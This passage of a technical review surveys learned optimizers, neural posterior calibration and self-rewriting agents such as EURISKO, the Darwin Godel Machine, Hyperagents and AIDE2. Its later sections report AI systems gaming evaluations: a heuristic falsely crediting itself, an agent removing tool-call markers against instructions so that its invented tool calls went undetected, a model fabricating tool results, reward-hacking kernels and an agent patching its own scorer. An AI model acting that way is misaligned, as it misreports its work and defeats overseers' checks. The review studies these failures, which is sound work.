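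Discovering the released version, Disco103, from 103 games designed by people took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) reports that Disco103 can match or beat human-designed rules on Atari and two other sets of games.

It did less well when Gaspard used it to train small agents for only 4 million steps. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a standard hand-designed method, using five agents per game. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between agents:

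| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Qbert | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

DQN was better on four of the six games. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the original DiscoRL agents learned from images, used larger networks and trained for up to 200 million steps. But it shows that a rule discovered under those conditions may not be the best choice for smaller problems.

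Gaspard also discovered a new rule by the same method, using 16 games generated by random neural networks. It improved on its untrained starting point in all 26 games tested, but the results could depend heavily on the random seed. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard ran the discovery process only once, so it is unknown how much the rule itself would vary between attempts.

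### DiscoRL with partners that also learn

DiscoRL's designers discovered its learning rule, Disco103, in games with a single learner. In November 2026, Luo and Li tested the rule in cooperative games where the agent's partner was also learning. Researchers usually measure progress in such games by the team's score, but the score can rise because the partner improved.

Let $J(F,P)$ be the score when agent $F$ plays with partner $P$, and let 0 and $T$ mark the start and end of training. Luo and Li split the team's progress as follows:

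$$J(F_T,P_T)-J(F_0,P_0) = \underbrace{J(F_T,P_0)-J(F_0,P_0)}_{\text{agent's own gain}} + \text{everything else}$$

"Everything else" includes the partner's improvement and anything that works only when this pair plays together. In a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066, but the agent's own contribution was −0.119, so the other terms added 1.185. A researcher looking only at the team score would have thought the rule was working well, although the agent had become slightly worse with its original partner. Part of that loss could come from the agent adapting to a more competent partner, since the original one was untrained.

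Training for eight times as long reversed the ranking of Disco103 and MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. Disco103 scored lower at first but was ahead after about a million steps, both with its own partner and with ten unfamiliar ones. Anyone using a short benchmark to choose between them for a long run would have picked the lower-scoring method.

Luo and Li also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. MAPPO scored 18.49 with the partner it had trained with but only 2.99 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar ones. MAPPO's agents had apparently learned routines that only their own partners knew. They collided with or blocked unfamiliar partners 28 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for Disco103.

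Disco103's advantage over MAPPO was that its score with unfamiliar partners fell less during training. MAPPO's score fell by 9.81 points, and Luo and Li put Disco103's change at 6.43 points better. This implies that Disco103's score fell by about 3.4 points, so neither method made its agents better at working with unfamiliar partners.

The source of the partner's training data also mattered. In a task where simulated robots shelter each other from the wind, Disco103 did well when its partner learned from the games they played together, but much worse when the partner learned from separate games, especially if the sheltering effect was strong. In long navigation runs, however, training with a partner that learned separately raised the success rate with unfamiliar partners from 46 to 56 per cent. Either result would have been hard to predict from the single-player benchmarks.

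### Rare instabilities

Most of these experiments report an average over a few runs, which can hide occasional failures. If an optimizer fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, the probability of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Five successful runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A single successful run, such as training one large language model, is compatible with almost any failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, which nobody could afford with billion-parameter models.

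The choice of summary statistic also matters. Readers can't tell from the median score of 271 that two of Gaspard's five Space Invaders agents failed. The average, 178, suggests a problem but doesn't describe any of the five agents well.

VeLO's results show the same problem across tasks. VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks in the main comparison. Metz and colleagues also tested it on a wider set of 109 tasks, which included training other learned optimizers. VeLO's median speed-up over the baseline there was 2.18, compared with 1.75 for heavily tuned NAdamW. But at the fifth percentile, VeLO's speed-up was 0.02 and NAdamW's was 1.07. A speed-up of 0.02 means that the baseline needed only 2 per cent of the time to do as well. NAdamW would therefore be the better choice for someone who needs to avoid failed runs, even though VeLO is typically faster.

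Benchmarks also stop after a fixed number of steps. The optimizer that diverged after 8,000 steps would have passed a 5,000-step test, no matter how many times researchers repeated it. They can find such failures more efficiently by making runs longer or networks wider until the optimizer fails, as Thérien and colleagues did. This shows where an optimizer stops working and can help identify the cause, but it does not measure how often optimizers fail in ordinary use.

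## Experiments with learned inference on unfamiliar data

### Testing posteriors on simulated data

A learned optimizer's failure is usually visible in the loss, but a failed inference network still returns a smooth, plausible distribution, so researchers need a separate test. They usually draw a parameter $\theta$ from the prior, simulate a dataset $y$ using $\theta$, and check whether the network's posterior for $y$ is consistent with the known $\theta$.

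*Expected coverage* is the share of simulated datasets for which this works out at a given level:

$$C(1-\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_0,\ y\sim\ell(\theta,\cdot)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\in R_{1-\alpha}(y)\}\Big]$$

Here $R_{1-\alpha}(y)$ is the smallest region to which the network assigns probability $1-\alpha$. A 95 per cent region should contain the true parameter in 95 per cent of cases. The network is overconfident if this happens less often and conservative if it happens more often.

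Suppose the exact posterior is always a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the network puts the centre in the right place but gives a standard deviation of 0.7. Its 95 per cent interval extends $1.96\times0.7\approx1.37$ on either side of the centre. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, about 830 of these intervals would contain the true value, instead of 950.

*Simulation-based calibration* uses the same simulated pairs but is based on ranks. For each dataset, the tester draws, say, 99 values from the network's posterior and counts how many lie below the true parameter. If the posterior is right, all 100 possible counts are equally likely. In the example, the five lowest and five highest counts would come up about 25 per cent of the time instead of 10. A posterior that is too wide gives too many counts in the middle, and a biased one gives too many at one end.

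A network that always returns the prior passes both tests, so *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) also plots the network's estimates against the true parameters, which would reveal such a network immediately.

Passing the test also shows only that the network's coverage is about right on average. A network's 95 per cent intervals could miss the truth every time on 1 per cent of simulated datasets and have the right coverage on all the others. Its overall coverage would then be 94.05 per cent. With 500 test datasets, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the test would probably not detect the problem. A user whose real dataset belonged to that 1 per cent would get a wrong answer even though the network had passed. And if the real data come from a process that the simulator does not describe, no number of simulated tests can show how well the network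 works on them.

### The 2021 benchmark

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured coverage for seven methods on seven problems, ranging from a toy example to particle collisions and gravitational waves. They gave the methods between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worse with few simulations, but a large number did not guarantee good coverage.

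Two of the seven methods use no neural network. They simulate from many parameter values and keep those whose output resembles the real data. These methods were overconfident too, so neural networks are not the only cause of overconfidence. Methods that start afresh for each dataset tended to do worse than amortized ones. Some of these choose new simulations according to their current posterior, so if they wrongly exclude a region early on, they may never run the simulations that would correct the mistake.

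Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence does more harm in science than excessive caution, because an overconfident posterior can lead researchers to rule out a correct value, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out some wrong values.

Amortized methods are much easier to check. Testing one took about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with 2,800 for a method that must start again for each dataset. The test also examines the same network that the scientist will use, whereas for the other methods it only shows how well the procedure tends to work.

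Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, but the averaged posterior could still be overconfident. The user could also relabel the intervals. In the example above, the network's 99.5 per cent interval contains the truth 95 per cent of the time, so the user could report it as a 95 per cent interval. This corrects the average coverage but does not correct the posterior for any particular dataset.

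*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops two further remedies. The first, balancing, adds a penalty during training that favours less confident answers. The second uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible weight settings, and is meant for simulators too slow to run more than a few times. Both reduced overconfidence in experiments.

### Training for the worst case

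*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) attributes overconfidence to overfitting. When trained on few simulations, a network can lower its training loss by placing narrow posterior peaks around the training parameters. It then does badly on new datasets, where the true parameter lies elsewhere.

Their method minimizes the worst loss over every distribution close to the simulated one. Roughly, these are the distributions that one can reach by moving the simulated points a root-mean-square distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Finding the worst case exactly takes too much computation, so they use an approximation:

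$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_{z}\,\ell_i\|^2}, \qquad \ell_i=-\log q(\theta_i\mid y_i)$$

The gradient is with respect to the simulated pair $z=(\theta,y)$, not the network's weights. The second term penalizes posteriors that change steeply near the training points. For a bell curve, halving the width makes the slope of $\ell$ four times as steep at the same distance from the centre, so the penalty pushes the network towards wider posteriors.

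Laplante and colleagues tested the method on four simulators, using 1,024 to 16,384 simulations. Ordinary training was overconfident on two of them, including a predator–prey model, and remained so with more simulations. The new method was conservative on one of these two, but still slightly overconfident on the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations. On the other two simulators, the new method's coverage was close to correct. Ordinary training also did well there on average, but its results varied more between runs.

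The largest improvement came on a cosmology problem with only 900 training simulations. Ordinary training produced severely overconfident results, and balancing left coverage far too low. The new method came closest to the right coverage. But this test used only 100 simulated universes, so a measured coverage of 95 per cent would have a standard error of about two percentage points. To isolate the effect of the new objective, the researchers trained the networks in the main comparison for 1,000 passes over the data without using early stopping, the usual precaution against overfitting. Ordinary training may therefore look worse in these results than it would in normal use.

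The extra robustness takes more computation. With 1,024 predator–prey simulations, ordinary training took 73 seconds on a graphics processor, and the new method took 93 seconds with a fixed $\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ by trial on held-out simulations raised the total to 1,521 seconds. The added time may be acceptable when a single simulation takes hours.

They also prove that, for a large enough $\varepsilon$, the exact worst-case loss bounds the error in coverage with high probability. The networks in the experiments do not have this guarantee. For one of the simulators with 1,024 simulations, the theory gives $\varepsilon\approx8.9$, while values around 0.001 worked best in practice. The theorem also applies only to data from the simulator, so it gives no guarantee if the simulator is wrong.

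### Data that the simulator could not have produced

Suppose a scientist measures a quantity 100 times, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and a faulty instrument shifts 20 of the measurements by 8 units. The average moves by 1.6 units. If the prior is also a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its centre is now 16 standard deviations from where it should be. A network that receives only the average cannot detect the fault, and it will return an equally narrow posterior in the wrong place. (So would exact Bayesian inference under the same model.)

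Much smaller changes can also cause errors if someone chooses them to fool the network. In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (2023), Glöckler, Deistler and Macke found that almost imperceptible changes to the data could drastically alter the network's posterior, both on several benchmark problems and on a real example from neuroscience. The error in such cases comes from the network, since the data have hardly changed.

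Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, deal with outliers by leaving the trained network alone and correcting its input. Their method applies to networks that receive a summary of the data, such as an average. It describes each measurement by 512 cosine functions. A cosine never exceeds 1, so even an extreme measurement can change the average of these values only slightly. The method then works as follows:

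1. Before use, a second network learns to predict these 512 averages from a summary, using the simulations that already exist.
2. For a real dataset, the method compares the actual averages with those predicted from the observed summary. If the mismatch is within the range of 95 per cent of simulated datasets, it keeps the original summary.
3. Otherwise it searches for the summary whose predicted averages best match the real ones.
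4. The original network receives this new summary and returns a posterior.

In an example like the one with the faulty instrument, the method recovered nearly the same summary as the clean data would have given, and the posterior moved back to the true parameters. It also helped when Gaussian noise replaced up to half of the images of a protein.

The check in step 2 sometimes missed small shifts and left the posterior uncorrected, so the error could be larger for moderate outliers than for extreme ones. The method also worked less well when a large share of the data was bad, and its advantage shrank as the number of values in each measurement grew. Khoo and colleagues prove robustness only in the limit of very small contamination.

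Another experiment used an epidemic model with case counts in which 5 per cent of weekend infections were counted on the following Monday. Correcting the summary gave better results than the ordinary network, but training a network with random errors added to the simulated summaries worked better still. That approach requires the designer to anticipate errors before training, while a corrected summary can be used with an existing network.

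### Learning from real data without known parameters

Simulations come with the true parameters attached, but real data do not, so a network cannot use real data in ordinary training. Self-consistency losses avoid this problem by rearranging Bayes' rule:

$$Z(y)=\frac{\ell(\theta,y)\,\pi_0(\theta)}{\pi(\theta\mid y)}$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $\theta$, so the right-hand side must be the same for every $\theta$. Suppose an unknown quantity is either A or B, with equal prior probability, and the data have a likelihood of 0.2 under each. If the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, the right-hand side is $0.1/0.7\approx0.14$ for A and $0.1/0.3\approx0.33$ for B. The two values are equal, at 0.2, only if the network gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Training can therefore use real data for which the true $\theta$ is unknown, by reducing how much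 the logarithm of the right-hand side varies with $\theta$.

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, tested this in a model with 20 unknown averages, each drawn from a prior centred at 0. They added 32 datasets centred at 5 to the training data, without giving the network their parameters. The network's estimates of $Z$ were then almost exact for new datasets centred at 5, and a small error remained for datasets centred at 8.

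They also used $Z$ to compare two models of the same data. The ratio of the models' $Z$ values, called the Bayes factor, measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other. The extra training helped most when the test data resembled the additional datasets. When the shift was twice as large, a bias remained. Networks that predicted the evidence or the models' probabilities without first estimating a posterior gave inaccurate Bayes factors on shifted data, with or without the extra training.

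The results depend on knowing the likelihood. If a second network estimates it instead, the two networks can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. Kucharský and colleagues found that the benefit was unreliable in this case. But a user who knows the likelihood can also correct the network's answer with importance weighting or a Markov chain, so the main advantage of self-consistency training is speed when there are many datasets to analyze.

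### The amortized Bayesian workflow

Li and colleagues use a three-step workflow that combines a fast network with slower, more reliable methods. They use the slower methods only for datasets that fail a check.

*Step 1* asks whether the dataset looks like the training data. It reduces each dataset to a short summary $s(y)$ and calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the simulated ones:

$$D(y)=\sqrt{(s(y)-\mu_s)^\top\,\Sigma_s^{-1}\,(s(y)-\mu_s)}$$

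Here $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ are the mean and covariance of the simulated summaries. If the summary is a single number, $D$ is how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. The workflow rejects any dataset with a larger $D$ than 95 per cent of the simulated ones, and otherwise accepts the network's posterior.

*Step 2* applies importance weighting to 2,000 draws from the network for each rejected dataset. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the result depends on only a handful of draws. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights and uses it to smooth them. The fitted shape parameter, $\hat k$, also measures how extreme the weights are, and the workflow accepts the result if $\hat k\le0.7$.

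The threshold reflects how quickly the required number of draws grows as $\hat k$ rises. For small samples, Li and colleagues give the limit on $\hat k$ as $1-1/\log_{10}S$, where $S$ is the number of draws. By this formula, a $\hat k$ of 0.7 requires about 2,200 draws, 0.8 requires 100,000 and 0.9 requires 10 billion.

*Step 3* runs Markov chain Monte Carlo on whatever is left. It starts 2,048 short chains in parallel from the network's draws and accepts the result if the chains agree closely enough. In two of the four test problems, these starting points clearly helped the chains settle faster, even though the workflow had already rejected the draws as an approximation of the posterior.

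The four problems were a model of extreme values, a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, a model of how mice respond to stimuli, and a model of human decisions. The last two used real data. The table shows where each dataset stopped, and compares the workflow's total time, including training, with an estimate for running step 3 on everything:

| Problem | Datasets | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Unresolved | Workflow (minutes) | Markov chains only (minutes) |
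|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse behaviour | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

Overall, 89 per cent of the datasets stopped at step 1 and about 2 per cent at step 3. The workflow took about 12 hours instead of an estimated 10 days. It saved the least time on the extreme-value model, for which Li and colleagues simulated the test data from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training.

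They warn that step 1 can accept poor posteriors. Its 5 per cent level is the rate of false alarms on ordinary simulated data and doesn't measure how many poor posteriors it accepts. In the yes-or-no problem, for example, all the datasets came from the simulator, so the 481 that step 1 rejected were all false alarms. Step 2 accepted most of them. The other 9,519 datasets were accepted with no further check.

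A short distance can be misleading for several reasons. If the simulated summaries form two clusters, a dataset halfway between them has a distance of almost zero, even though the simulator never produces one like it. The summary may also leave out whatever makes a dataset unusual, and the network may be inaccurate for some ordinary datasets. Li and colleagues found that distance and error were correlated when unusual datasets were present, but that some datasets with short distances still had poor posteriors.

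For important decisions, they recommend sending every dataset through step 2. At the speed in their experiments, this would take about 8 minutes for all 10,000 yes-or-no datasets and about 8 hours for the 15,000 human decision datasets, plus time for any additional datasets that go on to step 3. For the human decision datasets, this would remove much of the speed advantage, but the total would still be far below the estimated eight days for Markov chains alone. Steps 2 and 3 both require a known likelihood, so a scientist whose simulator doesn't have one must rely on step 1 or on more elaborate tests that are sensitive to how they are set up.

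### An audit of prior-data fitted networks

In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues measured how closely the predictions of prior-data fitted networks match the exact Bayesian answer. Earlier comparisons used simple, low-dimensional data and small tables, and the Markov chain meant to supply the correct answer did worse than the network.

The exact answer cannot be computed under the priors of current networks, so Hülskamp and colleagues built a prior that allowed a good approximation. They kept the realistic columns from TabICL's generator (TabICL is a network similar to TabPFN) but produced the labels with a small random neural network. They then trained a large version of TabICL from scratch on this prior and compared it with 24 Markov chains per task.

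The network was almost as accurate as the Markov chains across a range of table sizes. The remaining gap depended mostly on which table sizes were common in training. The network was less accurate on small tables when all sizes were equally likely, and less accurate on large tables when training favoured small ones. This pattern is expected when a guarantee holds only on average over the training data.

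Averaging several separately trained networks consistently improved predictions, including for full-size TabICL models on 30 real classification datasets. Creating variants of already trained networks and learning a distribution over one network's weights both take less compute, but they improved predictions little.

The audit's comparison with Markov chains used data from the training prior, but real tables come from other sources. The harm from such a shift depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose a network's excess loss is 0.01 on small tables and 0.10 on large ones. If training contained equal numbers of each, the average excess loss was 0.055. It falls to 0.019 for a user whose tables are 90 per cent small, but rises to 0.091 for one whose tables are 90 per cent large. A detector that measures only the distance between training and use would raise the same alarm in both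 cases.

### The martingale test

Language models also make predictions from examples in their input, but without a specified prior to follow. Researchers can still test whether the models' predictions could be Bayesian under any prior. When the order of the examples doesn't matter, Bayesian predictions have the martingale property, meaning that the current prediction equals the average of the predictions after seeing the next example, weighted by how likely each possible next example is.

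Take a coin that has landed heads 7 times in 10, with every bias equally plausible beforehand. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. It would become 9/13 after another head and 8/13 after a tail, and the weighted average is

$$\frac23\times\frac9{13}+\frac13\times\frac8{13}=\frac23$$

Now suppose a language model also starts at 2/3, but moves to 0.75 after a head and 0.62 after a tail. No prior could produce these answers, because their weighted average is about 0.71, which means the model's predictions drift towards heads before it has received any new information.

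In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes ran tests of this kind and found violations of the martingale property. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more examples as Bayesian learning requires. The models tested are now more than two years old. A newer model that passed would not necessarily predict well, since a model that answered 0.5 for every toss would also satisfy the property.

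## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

### EURISKO

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an early program that rewrote its own rules while it ran. These rules were heuristics that suggested what to try next, such as looking at extreme cases of a concept that had already proved interesting. EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth, raised it when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery, and spent more time on heuristics with a high worth. The program stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts it studied, so it could also create new heuristics.

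One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one falsely added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to the whole program, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

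### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. Have a language model read the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and propose one general improvement.
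3. Let the parent edit a copy of its own code to add the improvement.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on larger sets if it does well enough.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate, because choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours lucky ones.

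Most of the improvements were sensible engineering. Later agents could view selected lines and replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. These changes still helped when the researchers switched to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. The improvements transferred less consistently between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored twice as high as the first agent on Polyglot, but the one developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent.

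Progress soon slowed in the version where the agent doing the editing never changed. Progress also suffered in the version without an archive, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A strict acceptance test such as the Two-Gate rule would have rejected both and cut off the path to the best agent. Keeping them was safe enough here because the archive stored agents only for further development, and nobody was using them for real work.

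### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that invents a tool call tends to imitate earlier log entries, so it copies the markers too. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the scoring function counted the tool call as invented. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, but only agents that invented no tool calls could earn the second point.

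Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried ways of handling invented tool calls, such as deleting them from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had changed the log format so that real tool calls no longer left markers, although it had been instructed not to change the markers. The model still invented tool calls, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the scoring function found none.

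The agents could not see the scoring functions in this run. Zhang and colleagues found that such "objective hacking" happened more often when agents could see the functions, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions helped but was not enough, because the agent still controlled the log that the functions read. EURISKO's list of discoverers had the same weakness. If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, this trick would have failed.

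### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's second step uses fixed instructions that people wrote for coding agents. The design also assumes that as agents get better at the benchmark, they get better at improving themselves. This is plausible when both are coding tasks, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

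A hyperagent therefore combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including itself. It can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way the program calls the language model. The evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the number of rounds stay fixed. So does the rule for picking parents, except in a side experiment. That rule gives agent $i$ the weight

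$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the three best scores, and $n_i$ is the number of working children it has. Suppose the three best agents average 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of $0.5\times0.2=0.10$. One that scores 0.5 and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it.

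Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, while in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
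|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the original system, but their lead over the version with hand-written instructions was not statistically significant. On coding, where the original instructions already suited the task, they did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their main benefit was that nobody had to rewrite the instructions for each new task. In paper review, the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to produce readable answers.

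### Which improvements transferred

The next experiment tested whether a meta agent that had developed on these two tasks would be better at improving agents for a third, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues froze the meta agent, let it produce task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much better the best one was than the one it started from. By transferring the two parts separately, they could also tell which one mattered:

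| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain in score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, hyperagents had written code to track scores across generations and to keep notes. One note recorded that the latest paper reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers because the previous change had gone too far, and a later note described a fix. Tracking scores and keeping notes are useful for any task. Meta agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with hand-written instructions produced no gain on the new task.

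The initial grader also scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, so part of the 0.63 gain comes from fixing that basic error. However, an untrained meta agent usually failed to make even that fix in 50 rounds.

The advantage was much smaller in longer runs in which the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, systems started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred parts gave the search a head start, but the experiment does not show that gains in a system's ability to improve itself build on one another.

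### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of self-rewriting code to agents that do AI research. It describes AIDE², a two-loop system that the company Weco AI presented in September 2026. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, then tries out changes and submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

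The research agent sees a public score for each solution it tries. The outer loop instead judges the agent by private scores on data that the research agent never sees:

$$g(a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{priv}}(\hat x_t)$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the solution that agent $a$ submits for task $t$, and $r_t^{\text{priv}}$ is its private score. The system keeps a rewrite only if this grade is higher than the best so far. Every agent has the same budget, so none can get a better grade by using a larger one.

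In the main run of AIDE², the agent that proposed the rewrites was a product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It stayed fixed while the research agent it rewrote changed, so AIDE² changed less of its own machinery in this run than the Darwin Gödel Machine or Hyperagents did.

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other full runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The table gives one standard error for each average:

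| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| Machine learning research (FML-Bench, per cent) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

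The final agent outperformed the starting agent in every test. It clearly beat the human-engineered agent in the programming contests and did about as well on both machine learning benchmarks. Weather forecasting was unlike any of the tasks used to select agents, yet both evolved agents that the researchers tested found nearly the same good solution in all three runs. The other agents found a comparable solution at most once.

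Two changes probably account for much of the gain. First, the starting agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the final agent divides its effort between five strategies, such as "aggressive rewrite" and "robust simple". Every five steps it also continues from its best solution under a different strategy. Second, the starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, and on some long runs this history grew too long for the language model to read. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which typically made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

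One accepted change was meant to keep the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. It penalized scores far from the median of the top candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that this rule had never changed which solution the agent chose, though someone reading the code might have taken it for a working safeguard. More generally, they say they do not know which parts of the agent matter and which are leftovers.

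### Less reward hacking and a repaired scorer

Selecting agents by score could easily have made them better at gaming scores. To check for this, Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. The selection had not included this kind of task. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

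They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 per cent faster on its own, but less than half of the speed-up survived in training or the kernel crashed there. A kernel that ran three times as fast alone but no faster in training would count. There were 38 cases, each pairing a kernel with a training program:

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|---|
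| Starting agent | 55 per cent | 21 |
| After 47 proposals | 39 per cent | 15 |
| Final agent | 32 per cent | 12 |
| Human-engineered agent | 39 per cent | 15 |

Chance could just barely explain the fall from 21 cases to 12, and the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is only three cases. The measure also does not distinguish a deliberate trick from a legitimate kernel that happens to work badly inside a larger program. Still, the rate fell at both later measurements, although the outer loop never selected directly for a lower rate. One possible cause is an instruction that the final agent adds to every request for code, which tells the language model that hidden data will determine the score and asks for solutions that generalize. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrite was responsible.

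The final agent also repaired a faulty scorer. In one of the selection tasks, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present this as good behaviour, since the agent fixed the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

But the repair also let code written by the system change how the evaluator behaved. A less helpful patch might have changed it in the same way. The patched agent could also get partial credit where earlier agents got none, so some of the rise in its grade may not reflect better research. The four outside benchmarks do not have this problem.

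### Whether a better agent is a better improver

If improved agents were also better at making improvements, progress could speed up. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop. They compared it with the human-engineered agent, running each three times for 50 steps. Both started by rewriting the same research agent.

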